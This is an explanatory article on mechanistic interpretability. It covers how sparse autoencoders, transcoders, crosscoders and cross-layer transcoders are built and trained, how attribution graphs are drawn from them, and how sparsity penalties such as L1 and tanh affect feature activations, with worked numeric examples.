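# What Carried Over from Sparse Autoencoders to Transcoders, Crosscoders and Attribution Graphs

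## What sparse autoencoders, transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs are

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs are tools for studying what happens inside a neural network, usually a large language model. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are themselves fairly simple neural networks, which researchers train on the internal activity of the model under study to re-express that activity in units a person can understand. An attribution graph is a diagram of how such units influence one another while the model processes one particular text. Sparse autoencoders came first, and the other methods use many of the same techniques.

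### Inside a language model

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original representation and everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. Later layers can read what an early layer wrote there unless one of them erases it.

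A layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention heads copy information from one token's residual stream to another's, which is how a word early in a sentence can affect a prediction at the end. The MLP works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result back to the original size. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons.

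Neurons in language models are often hard to interpret, even though neurons seem like the natural thing to study and some in image models have a clear job, such as detecting curves. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. You learn very little about what the model is doing from knowing that such a neuron is active, and an explanation built from thousands of them explains little.

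The usual explanation for this is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. The drawback is interference, because when one concept is active, concepts with overlapping directions look slightly active too. Interference is a small problem if each concept is rare, because rare concepts seldom occur together. In one experiment, the networks had to fit five artificial concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each concept was inactive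 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

On this account, the meaningful unit is a direction spread over many neurons, and a single neuron is hard to interpret because it is part of many directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes as a hypothesis the idea that large language models work this way.

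### One token through a sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector is the sum of a few directions out of a large fixed set, one can try to learn the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with two steps, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

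Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector for one token, from the residual stream or from an MLP layer. The encoder matrix $W_e$ has one row per feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, a vector of length one, by that strength and adds everything up to get $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the reconstruction. The vectors $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are constant offsets, or biases. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

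$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term, the sparsity penalty, punishes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

A feature is one learned unit of this kind, with its encoder row and decoder direction, and the dictionary is the full set of features. Many papers call a feature a latent. The word "feature" can also be taken to mean a direction that the language model itself uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these unknown directions from the ones the dictionary has learned. It states as a goal that every direction the model uses should have a close match among the learned ones, but the loss does not guarantee this.

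Small numbers make the procedure concrete. Take an invented model whose activation vectors have only two entries, and an SAE with four features pointing right, up, left and down, the same opposed pairs that the toy networks arrived at. Let each encoder row equal the feature's direction, let every encoder bias be −0.4, and let $\mathbf{b}_d$ be (0.5, 0.5). A token arrives with the activation vector (2.5, 0.8). Subtracting $\mathbf{b}_d$ leaves (2.0, 0.3), and the encoder compares this with each feature:

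| Feature | Direction | Match with (2.0, 0.3) | After adding the bias | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |

Only feature 1 is active. The decoder returns 1.6 × (1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5) = (2.1, 0.5), which differs from the real vector by 0.4 in one entry and 0.3 in the other. The squared error is 0.25. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.16, so the loss for this token is 0.41. Training on this token alone would raise feature 1 to 1.95, beyond which the penalty grows faster than the error shrinks. The reconstruction omits the small upward component of 0.3. Discrepancies like these make up the reconstruction error, which the SAE's successors also have.

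L0 is the number of active features per token, averaged over many tokens. For the token above, 1 of 4 features is active. Real dictionaries are much larger, and a much smaller fraction of their features is active on each token. Bricken and colleagues took an MLP layer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on activations from 8 billion data points, then studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely. The sparse models behind attribution graphs can have millions of features across all layers, with on the order of a hundred active per token.

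The loss does not specify what each feature means, so people work that out after training by looking at the text that activates the feature and at what changes when they remove it. One feature that Cunningham and colleagues examined is active mostly on apostrophes, and deleting it from the residual stream mainly lowers the probability the model gives to "s" coming next, as in "let's". Separate features respond to the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't", so the dictionary divides apostrophes into narrower categories than most people would.

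### What the successors add

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features describe a step of the computation, whereas an SAE's features describe the activations at one point in the model. A crosscoder has one set of features for several layers, or for several models, so a concept that persists across layers needs only one feature. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how much each active feature, input token and error term contributed to other features and to the model's output.

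*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an attribution graph for a model that correctly completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model could not have memorised the acronym. The graph has three main paths, which start at the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each leads to features that promote the first letter of its word, and from there to a feature for saying "DAG" and to the output. The word National has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by steering attention, which their method does not explain.

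### From image patches to language models

The idea of a sparse code is older than language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), the psychologists Olshausen and Field looked for a set of basic patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to reconstruct small patches of nature photographs. Their objective added the squared reconstruction error to a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. One penalty they tried was the absolute value of the activity, which makes the objective nearly the same as that of the SAE above. The resulting patterns were localised, oriented edges, much like those that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), considered codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, as superposition requires. This kind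 of work is called dictionary learning.

Classical dictionary learning searches for the right combination of patterns separately for each input, which is slow. An SAE replaces the search with a single pass through the encoder. According to *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, researchers were training SAEs directly on images by 2011. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods on a language model before settling on the SAE. They chose it partly for its speed and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features the model itself cannot read, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

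SAEs on language models date from autumn 2023. In September, Cunningham and colleagues published results on the residual streams of two small open models, and in October, Bricken and colleagues published results on the one-layer model described above.

In June 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) took up transcoders, which others had proposed but not explored, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They wanted to trace how features in one layer give rise to features in a later one. SAEs leave the MLP between the two layers as a tangle of neurons, so any connection found through it holds only for the input at hand. When a transcoder replaces the MLP, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by a weight that is the same for every input.

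Crosscoders followed on 25 October 2024, when Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic released *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they called a preliminary note. In one motivating example, two concepts sit in the residual stream for several layers and combine into a third. Separate SAEs at each layer would need 13 features to describe this, most of them copies, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. The note also reports first experiments with cross-layer transcoders.

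In work published on 27 March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, built on both lines of work. They trained CLTs on an 18-layer model and on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, replaced each model's MLP layers with its CLT to obtain a replacement model, and drew attribution graphs from it. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. After they set aside the easy test prompts, the replacement model using this CLT gave the same most likely next token as the original model on about half of the rest. That is a good match for such a drastic substitution, but the mismatches are a reason to be careful when drawing conclusions from the graphs.

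Other groups were already replicating and reusing transcoders and crosscoders in 2024. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applied transcoders and their circuit tracing to models of biological cells, and several groups used crosscoders in 2025 and 2026 to look for features that different models share. Other groups have used CLTs less. Barez and colleagues list only a study of how a model judges whether one number is greater than another, an open-source extension, and a 2026 analysis of multilingual representations. They attribute this to the difficulty of training CLTs at scale.

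### The toolchain and three grades of reuse

All of these methods depend on several parts. The training objective sets what the sparse model must predict, and the sparsity penalty keeps most features at zero. Training code collects activations from the model under study and fits the dictionary to them. Metrics such as L0 and reconstruction error help researchers judge the fit. Labels describe each feature in a few words, and interfaces let people browse the features and their examples. Attribution graphs also require computing how much each node contributed to the others.

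A part counts as reused unchanged if the successor can use it without modification. The clearest example is L0, the number of active features, which is counted the same way whatever those features predict. Dunefsky and colleagues ran the same standard evaluations, including mean L0, on SAEs and transcoders, so they could compare the two directly.

A part counts as adapted if it kept its central idea but had to be changed. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe the logic of their graph computation as essentially the same as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to features that write to many layers at once.

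A part counts as rebuilt if the successor's developers had to make a new one because the old version was inadequate. For example, Bricken and colleagues had published pages for browsing features one at a time. Such pages don't help a reader follow a path through an attribution graph, which can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after its less important parts are pruned. Ameisen and colleagues therefore designed an interactive interface for tracing paths.

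Whether a technique was adapted or rebuilt is sometimes a matter of judgement, and pruning is a borderline case. Dunefsky and colleagues traced backwards from one feature and kept only the strongest contributors at each step, while Ameisen and colleagues computed the whole graph, then cut whatever had little direct or indirect influence on the output.

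## What each method is trained to reconstruct

Transcoders and crosscoders keep the SAE's encoder, nonlinearity and decoder, but differ in what the encoder takes as input and what the decoder's output is trained to match. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Cross-Layer TopK*, a study of how to train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), that SAEs, transcoders and CLTs differ only in their inputs and outputs. This is true of the basic transcoder but slightly oversimplified for CLTs, which need many more decoder weights because they predict many layers at once.

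| Method | What a feature reads | What it helps predict |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activations at one point in the model | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP layer | The output of that MLP layer |
| Acausal crosscoder | Activations of several layers | The same activations of those layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | Activations of one layer | Activations of that layer and later ones |
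| CLT | The residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

### Transcoders and skip transcoders

Let $\mathbf{x}^\ell$ be the residual stream just before the MLP of layer $\ell$, and let $\mathbf{y}^\ell$ be that MLP's output for the same token. A transcoder for layer $\ell$ computes

$$\mathbf{f}^\ell = \sigma\big(W_e^\ell\,\mathbf{x}^\ell + \mathbf{b}_e^\ell\big)$$

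$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell = W_d^\ell\,\mathbf{f}^\ell + \mathbf{b}_d^\ell$$

where $\mathbf{f}^\ell$ lists the feature activations, $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity (originally ReLU), and the columns of $W_d^\ell$ are the features' decoder directions. Training minimises $\|\mathbf{y}^\ell-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell\|_2^2$ plus a sparsity penalty. An SAE's loss compares $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ with $\mathbf{x}$ in the same place, and Dunefsky and colleagues describe this as the only difference between the two methods. So the transcoder reuses the encoder, the nonlinearity and the penalty unchanged, and adapts one term of the loss.

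Because of that one term, a transcoder feature can write a different direction from the one it detects. An SAE feature has to write back roughly the direction it responds to, so in the two-dimensional example with four features, the feature that detected "right" also wrote "right". A transcoder feature can detect "right" and write "up", if that is how the MLP responds to such inputs. Its encoder vector describes a condition, and its decoder vector describes what the MLP does when that condition holds. An SAE on the MLP's output could also find the "up" direction, but its features wouldn't show which MLP inputs produce it.

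A transcoder also has the same form as the MLP layer it imitates, but it is much wider and has few units active on any token. This is why it can replace the MLP inside the model.

Sparsity does limit how well the substitute can work. If 50 features are active, a small change to the input can move the prediction in at most 50 directions, because each active feature contributes a single fixed vector. The real MLP can respond in as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed the skip transcoder to ease this limit. It adds a linear path from input to output:

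$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell = W_d^\ell\,\mathbf{f}^\ell + W_s^\ell\,\mathbf{x}^\ell + \mathbf{b}_d^\ell$$

The matrix $W_s^\ell$ has no sparsity penalty and can respond to inputs in every direction, so it can take over the linear part of the MLP's behaviour and leave the rest to the features. That part of the output is then no longer broken down into interpretable units. Skip transcoders have still become popular. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released them, alongside SAEs, for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

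### Why transcoder features connect and SAE features do not

Suppose one SAE describes the activations before an MLP layer and another describes those after it. To find out how much an earlier feature, with activation $f$, contributes to a later one, with activation $f'$, a standard method multiplies the earlier activation by a gradient:

$$f\,\frac{\partial f'}{\partial f} = f\,\frac{\partial f'}{\partial \mathbf{y}}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}}{\partial f}$$

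The last factor, the earlier feature's effect on the MLP's output $\mathbf{y}$, is the problem because it passes through the MLP's neurons, and which neurons are active depends on the whole input.

The effect of one feature on another through an MLP can depend on the input. Suppose an MLP has one neuron, which subtracts 1 from the first entry of the activation vector, applies ReLU, and writes the result to the second entry. Feature A represents the first entry before the layer, and feature B represents the second entry after it. If A has an activation of 0.6 and nothing else adds to the first entry, the neuron is off, and making A slightly stronger does not change B. If A has an activation of 2, the neuron is on, and each further unit of A adds a unit to B. If another feature has already pushed the first entry above 1, A affects B from its first unit. The connection from A to B is therefore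 0 on some inputs and 1 on others. A real layer has thousands of neurons, each with its own threshold.

Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature for Polish last names. An experiment on one input may show that this feature activates a later one, but it cannot show whether English last names would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature is active on some inputs where the later one is not. Averaging over many inputs gives a general answer but hides how important the connection is on any particular input.

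With transcoders, the neurons drop out. The residual stream is a running sum, so the input to the MLP at layer $m$ is the token's embedding (its initial vector), plus everything the attention heads have added, plus the outputs of all earlier MLPs. Each of those MLP outputs is, up to a constant and some error, a sum of transcoder decoder vectors multiplied by their activations. Feature $j$ at layer $m$ takes the dot product of this input with its encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_j^m$. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the part that comes directly from feature $i$ at an earlier layer $\ell$ is

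$$f_i^\ell\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i^\ell\cdot\mathbf{e}_j^m\big)$$

The activation $f_i^\ell$ changes with the text, while the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights and can be computed once for all texts. If the earlier feature's decoder vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the later feature's encoder vector is (0, 1), their dot product is 0.6. An activation of 2 then contributes 1.2, and an activation of 5 contributes 3, regardless of the rest of the text.

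The same arithmetic, applied to the model's token embeddings, gives a list of the tokens that would directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues could tell from the weights alone that the feature responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

Feature $j$ is still nonlinear because it is active only if the sum of its contributions clears its threshold. The linear rule covers only that sum, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. Attention and normalisation add further complications, which attribution graphs handle by holding both fixed for the prompt being studied. Most importantly, the weights connect features of the transcoders, so how well they describe the language model depends on how well each transcoder imitates its MLP.

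### Crosscoders

A crosscoder keeps the SAE's aim of reconstructing what it reads, but covers a set of layers with a single list of features. In the notation above, the basic version by Lindsey and colleagues is

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_e^\ell\,\mathbf{x}^\ell + \mathbf{b}_e\Big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^\ell = W_d^\ell\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d^\ell$$

The loss is the sum of the squared errors across all layers plus a sparsity penalty that takes the size of each decoder vector into account. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, but all layers share the same $\mathbf{f}$, so a feature has one activation per token and a separate decoder vector in every layer.

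In a crosscoder, a feature counts as the same one in two layers if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction changes. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model, counted a feature as the same only if it had the same direction in every layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that letting the direction change matters, because most features' directions drifted substantially across layers, even between layers where the feature stayed strong. The directions were still much more stable than expected by chance.

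A crosscoder can read from and reconstruct any set of layers. It is an SAE if it reads and reconstructs the same single layer, and a transcoder if it reads an MLP's input and predicts that MLP's output. The remaining choice is whether features may read from layers later than the ones they help to reconstruct.

Lindsey and colleagues call the basic crosscoder acausal because a feature that is active due to something in layer 15 can contribute to the reconstruction of layer 3, although nothing in layer 15 can influence layer 3. This is harmless if the aim is a compact inventory of what the model represents, but it makes the basic crosscoder a poor fit for tracing how the model computes something, since its features don't follow the order of the computation.

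In the weakly causal version, each feature reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. No feature reconstructs a layer before the one it reads, but each is still trained partly to copy its input. A strictly causal feature helps predict only what comes after the point it reads from. The CLT is strictly causal, because its features read the residual stream just before an MLP and predict only the outputs of that MLP and later ones. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) divides crosscoders more coarsely into causal ones, which generalise transcoders by predicting later layers from earlier ones, and acausal ones, which generalise SAEs.

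Researchers use several of these forms side by side. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* is a set of sparse models for a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Its release page lists weakly causal crosscoders that cover four layers of the residual stream and CLTs that cover the MLP outputs of the whole model.

Lindsey and colleagues also tried a hybrid for a single MLP layer. Its features read only the residual stream before the MLP, but they reconstruct both that input and the MLP's output. The relative sizes of each feature's two decoder vectors separated the features into three clear groups: those found only before the MLP, those found on both sides, and those newly computed by the MLP. A plain transcoder isn't trained to represent the first group, because its loss covers only the output. One of the newly computed features was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional",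 and its strongest inputs were features for individual words of that kind.

### What an acausal crosscoder costs

To test whether layers share enough structure to make a crosscoder worthwhile, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. They normalised each layer's activations so that no layer would dominate the loss. For each training budget, they searched for the best number of features and training steps.

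A crosscoder feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector in each of the 18 layers, whereas an SAE feature has only one of each. A crosscoder with 10,000 features therefore takes as much computation per training step as 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each. If the crosscoder and the SAEs have the same total number of features, the crosscoder takes 18 times as much computation.

At equal feature counts, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than the SAEs because sharing features between layers left more of its dictionary for other concepts. It did worse at equal training compute, and with large budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Needing fewer features made up for most, but not all, of its 18-fold handicap in computation.

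The loss in this experiment also counts a crosscoder feature once for every layer it writes to. That is a fair measure of how sparsely a single layer can be described. For a short description of the entire model, it makes more sense to count each active feature once. The crosscoder did far better by that measure, because a concept that persists across layers can be counted up to 18 times across 18 SAEs.

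Designs that used less compute still faced the trade-off. When Lindsey and colleagues restricted each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed roughly linearly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no width gave most of the benefit for a small part of the compute. The weakly causal crosscoder was slightly less compute-efficient than SAEs and slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal crosscoder, but it needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to perform as well. They noted that these compute requirements come from a simple implementation. A decoder that skips inactive features would help the weakly causal version most, possibly enough to make it more compute-efficient than SAEs.

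There is more doubt now than in 2024 that crosscoder features span layers. Lindsey and colleagues judged this by the size of each feature's decoder vectors, which for most features peaks in one layer and often fades gradually on either side. *fmxcoders* (2026), a paper on a modified crosscoder, measured which layers make a feature activate. In standard crosscoders, only one or two layers did so on average, even though decoder sizes were spread evenly across layers. Features that depended on so few layers tended to pick up surface patterns such as digits, while those that drew on many layers detected recognisable concepts such as US states and cities. Large decoder vectors in many layers are therefore weak evidence that a feature spans those layers.

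### The cross-layer transcoder

In the same notation, a CLT computes

$$\mathbf{f}^\ell = \sigma\big(W_e^\ell\,\mathbf{x}^\ell\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell = \sum_{k\le\ell} W_d^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf{f}^k$$

The matrix $W_d^{k\to\ell}$ holds the decoder vectors from the features of layer $k$ to the MLP output of layer $\ell$. The loss sums $\|\mathbf{y}^\ell-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell\|_2^2$ over all layers. Ameisen et al. and Zhuo et al. both left out the bias terms.

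The output of layer 9 is now the joint work of features from layers 1 to 9, which means that the layers can no longer be trained one at a time. Links between features stay as simple as before. A feature that reads at layer $\ell$ has written to every MLP output from $\ell$ up to $m-1$ by the time a feature at layer $m$ reads the stream, so the weight between them is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of those decoder vectors:

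$$f_i^\ell\,\Big(\sum_{k=\ell}^{m-1}\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell\to k}\Big)\cdot\mathbf{e}_j^m$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can therefore represent a concept that the model builds up over five layers as one feature, which shortens the attribution graph. Per-layer transcoders may represent the same concept as a chain of five features.

The graph may also leave out intermediate steps. Suppose a model detects A in layer 3, computes B from A in layer 6, and writes something in layer 9 because of B. If B nearly always follows from A, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature that detects A can write what the model writes in layers 6 and 9. The reconstruction is just as good and uses fewer active features, but the explanation no longer includes the step from A to B, which the model does take. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026)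 showed this in a small Boolean model whose true computation was known. The CLT turned circuits with several steps into sums of one-step circuits.

Common sparsity penalties can push a CLT in this direction because they favour fewer active features. There is less evidence of this in real language models, though Lange and colleagues report preliminary cases where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders suggest sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that a causal explanation based on such features probably differs from what happens in the underlying model. The CLT is trained to match the MLP outputs, not the steps by which the model computes them.

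### Counting the weights

The other drawback of a CLT is its size. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source training library, describes a CLT trained on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The model has 16 layers, and the CLT has 65,536 features in each. Each decoder vector has 2,048 entries, the width of the residual stream.

A decoder matrix from the features of one layer to the output of one layer has 65,536 × 2,048 weights, or about 134 million. Per-layer transcoders need one such matrix for each of the 16 layers, or about 2.1 billion decoder weights in total. In the CLT, the features of layer 1 need 16 matrices, those of layer 2 need 15, and so on down to one for layer 16, for a total of 136 matrices and about 18.3 billion decoder weights.

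The per-layer transcoders and the CLT each have about 2.1 billion encoder weights. Leaving out biases, the per-layer transcoders have 4.3 billion weights in total and the CLT has 20.4 billion, many times more than the language model it is meant to explain.

With $L$ layers, the ratio between the sizes of the two decoders is $(L+1)/2$, here 8.5. Ameisen and colleagues give it as roughly half the number of layers. The number of decoder matrices in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines a public CLT for Gemma 2 2B that covers 26 layers and so needs 351 decoder matrices instead of 26. For the 36-layer model that Zhuo and colleagues studied, the ratio is 18.5, and they say the computation required kept them from training larger CLTs.

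Training a CLT therefore takes a great deal of compute for the number of features it has, but each feature can help reconstruct several layers, as in a crosscoder. When Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders trained using the same amount of compute, the CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others, because they needed far fewer features overall.

### Sharing decoder weights

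Several proposals would keep the cross-layer connections but drop most of the weights. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that one linear map for each pair of layers, shared by all features, might capture most of the benefit. For the Llama case, that would be 120 maps of 2,048 × 2,048 weights, about half a billion in total, instead of the 16 billion in the CLT's cross-layer decoders.

Skip transcoders already do something like this. The linear path in a later layer $m$ reads the whole residual stream, including what an earlier feature wrote there, so a feature with decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ has an effective decoder vector $W_s^m\mathbf{d}_i$ in that layer. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by several AI labs and research groups, tested whether skip transcoders could replace a cross-layer transcoder. On GPT-2, they reconstructed the MLP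 outputs better than plain transcoders, but the attribution graphs did not improve. The researchers suspect that the linear path also carries forward errors from earlier layers.

The same report introduces the incremental CLT, which ties weights together. All the matrices that write to layer $\ell$ become one:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell = W_d^\ell \sum_{k\le\ell}\mathbf{f}^k$$

In this design, feature 500 of layer 3 and feature 500 of layer 9 must write the same vector to layer 12. In effect there is only one feature 500, with an encoder and a decoder in every layer, and its activation at any layer is the sum of its encoders' outputs up to that layer. In the Llama example, the decoder shrinks back to 16 matrices, the same size as for per-layer transcoders. The computation shrinks too, because the program can keep a running total of the activations and decode it once per layer. Memory for the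 activations still grows, because training cannot discard one layer's activations before moving on to the next.

The tests on GPT-2 gave each design roughly the same number of weights, so per-layer transcoders had 131,072 features per layer, incremental CLTs had 98,304 and ordinary CLTs had 32,768. Incremental CLTs did about as well as per-layer transcoders, so the tying seems to lose what the cross-layer decoders had gained. Incremental CLTs with a linear skip path did about as well as ordinary CLTs, a result the researchers were still trying to understand.

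They also tried tying in the other direction, so that a feature writes the same vector to every layer it reaches. This version worked well only after they added a learned scale and offset for each target layer. It did not save computation the way the incremental CLT does, and it was no better at reconstruction.

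## Sparsity penalties and activation functions

The first transcoders took their activation function and sparsity penalty from SAEs. Researchers have since replaced both several times in SAEs, usually to correct a distortion that an earlier version caused, and have used the newer versions in transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs. The activation function determines when a feature is off, and the penalty pushes training towards turning more features off, so researchers have often changed the two together.

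### The L1 penalty and its two faults

Researchers want a low L0, but ordinary training cannot minimise it directly. Training lowers the loss through small changes to the weights, and a small change to an activation of 2, for example, leaves the number of active features the same. The original SAE loss therefore penalised the sum of the activations (their L1 norm), which falls smoothly as any activation falls.

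The L1 norm also depends on how strong the active features are, and this biases the result. Take a single feature with a true strength of 3, a decoder vector of length one, and $\lambda = 1$. If the encoder gives it the activation $a$, the loss is

$$(a-3)^2 + a$$

The derivative, $2(a-3)+1$, is zero at $a = 2.5$. The SAE could reconstruct the 3 exactly without using any more features, but the loss would then be 3 instead of 2.75.

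This underestimation is called shrinkage. The penalty lowers every activation by $\lambda/2$, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. When $\lambda = 1$, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.5, an example from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024). A true strength below 0.5 becomes zero. Scaling the activations back up after training only partly fixes this. The paper found that an SAE trained with the L1 penalty can also learn worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling does not repair.

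The second fault is a loophole. If you halve a feature's encoder weights and bias and double its decoder vector, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty halves. Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing every decoder vector at length one. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal notes from the company's interpretability team, put the length into the penalty instead:

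$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

Halving the activation and doubling the decoder vector now leaves the penalty unchanged. Anthropic considered this change the most important improvement to its SAE training since *Towards Monosemanticity*, and used the new setup to train dictionaries of several million features without trouble. The penalty still traded accuracy for sparsity. In an SAE with 131,072 features on the MLP layer of a one-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the number of active features per token from about 100 to 20 and raised the normalised reconstruction error from 3% to 13%. Anthropic also listed shrinkage as an unsolved problem.

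### Decoder length in crosscoders

Crosscoders adopted the decoder-weighted L1 penalty in October 2024, but a crosscoder feature has a decoder vector in every layer, so its length could mean two things. One option is to add up the lengths, which is the L1 norm of the per-layer norms. The other is to join the vectors into one long vector and take its length, which is the L2 norm of the per-layer norms:

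$$\sum_{\ell}\|\mathbf{d}_i^\ell\|_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{\sum_{\ell}\|\mathbf{d}_i^\ell\|_2^2}$$

Suppose a feature has a decoder vector of length one in each of 16 layers. The penalty multiplies its activation by 16 if it sums the decoder norms, and by 4 if it takes their L2 norm. For 16 separate SAEs that each had a copy of the feature, the multipliers would also add up to 16. The sum therefore makes a crosscoder's loss comparable with that of a set of SAEs, and it doesn't reduce the penalty when layers share a feature. The L2 version penalizes the shared feature a quarter as much as the separate copies, so training favours features that spread across layers.

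Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their crosscoder experiments. They noted that the L2 version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features across the model, and may be preferable when layer-specific features and comparisons with SAEs aren't needed. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that when a crosscoder covers two models, the sum encourages features that write to only one of them, while a joint norm produces no such features. However, some features that appear model-specific after L1 training are not actually specific to one model.

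For their CLT, Ameisen and colleagues concatenated each feature's decoder vectors, so they used the L2 version. By then they had also replaced the L1 penalty.

### Separating detection from strength

One way to reduce shrinkage is to use a penalty that levels off. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) described SAEs trained with a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises from 0 and flattens out as it approaches 1. In the example above, the loss becomes $(a-3)^2 + \tanh(a)$. At $a = 3$ the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so the minimum is at 2.995, almost the true value of 3. Near zero the slope is about 1, as with L1, so a feature with a true strength of 0.4 still goes to zero.

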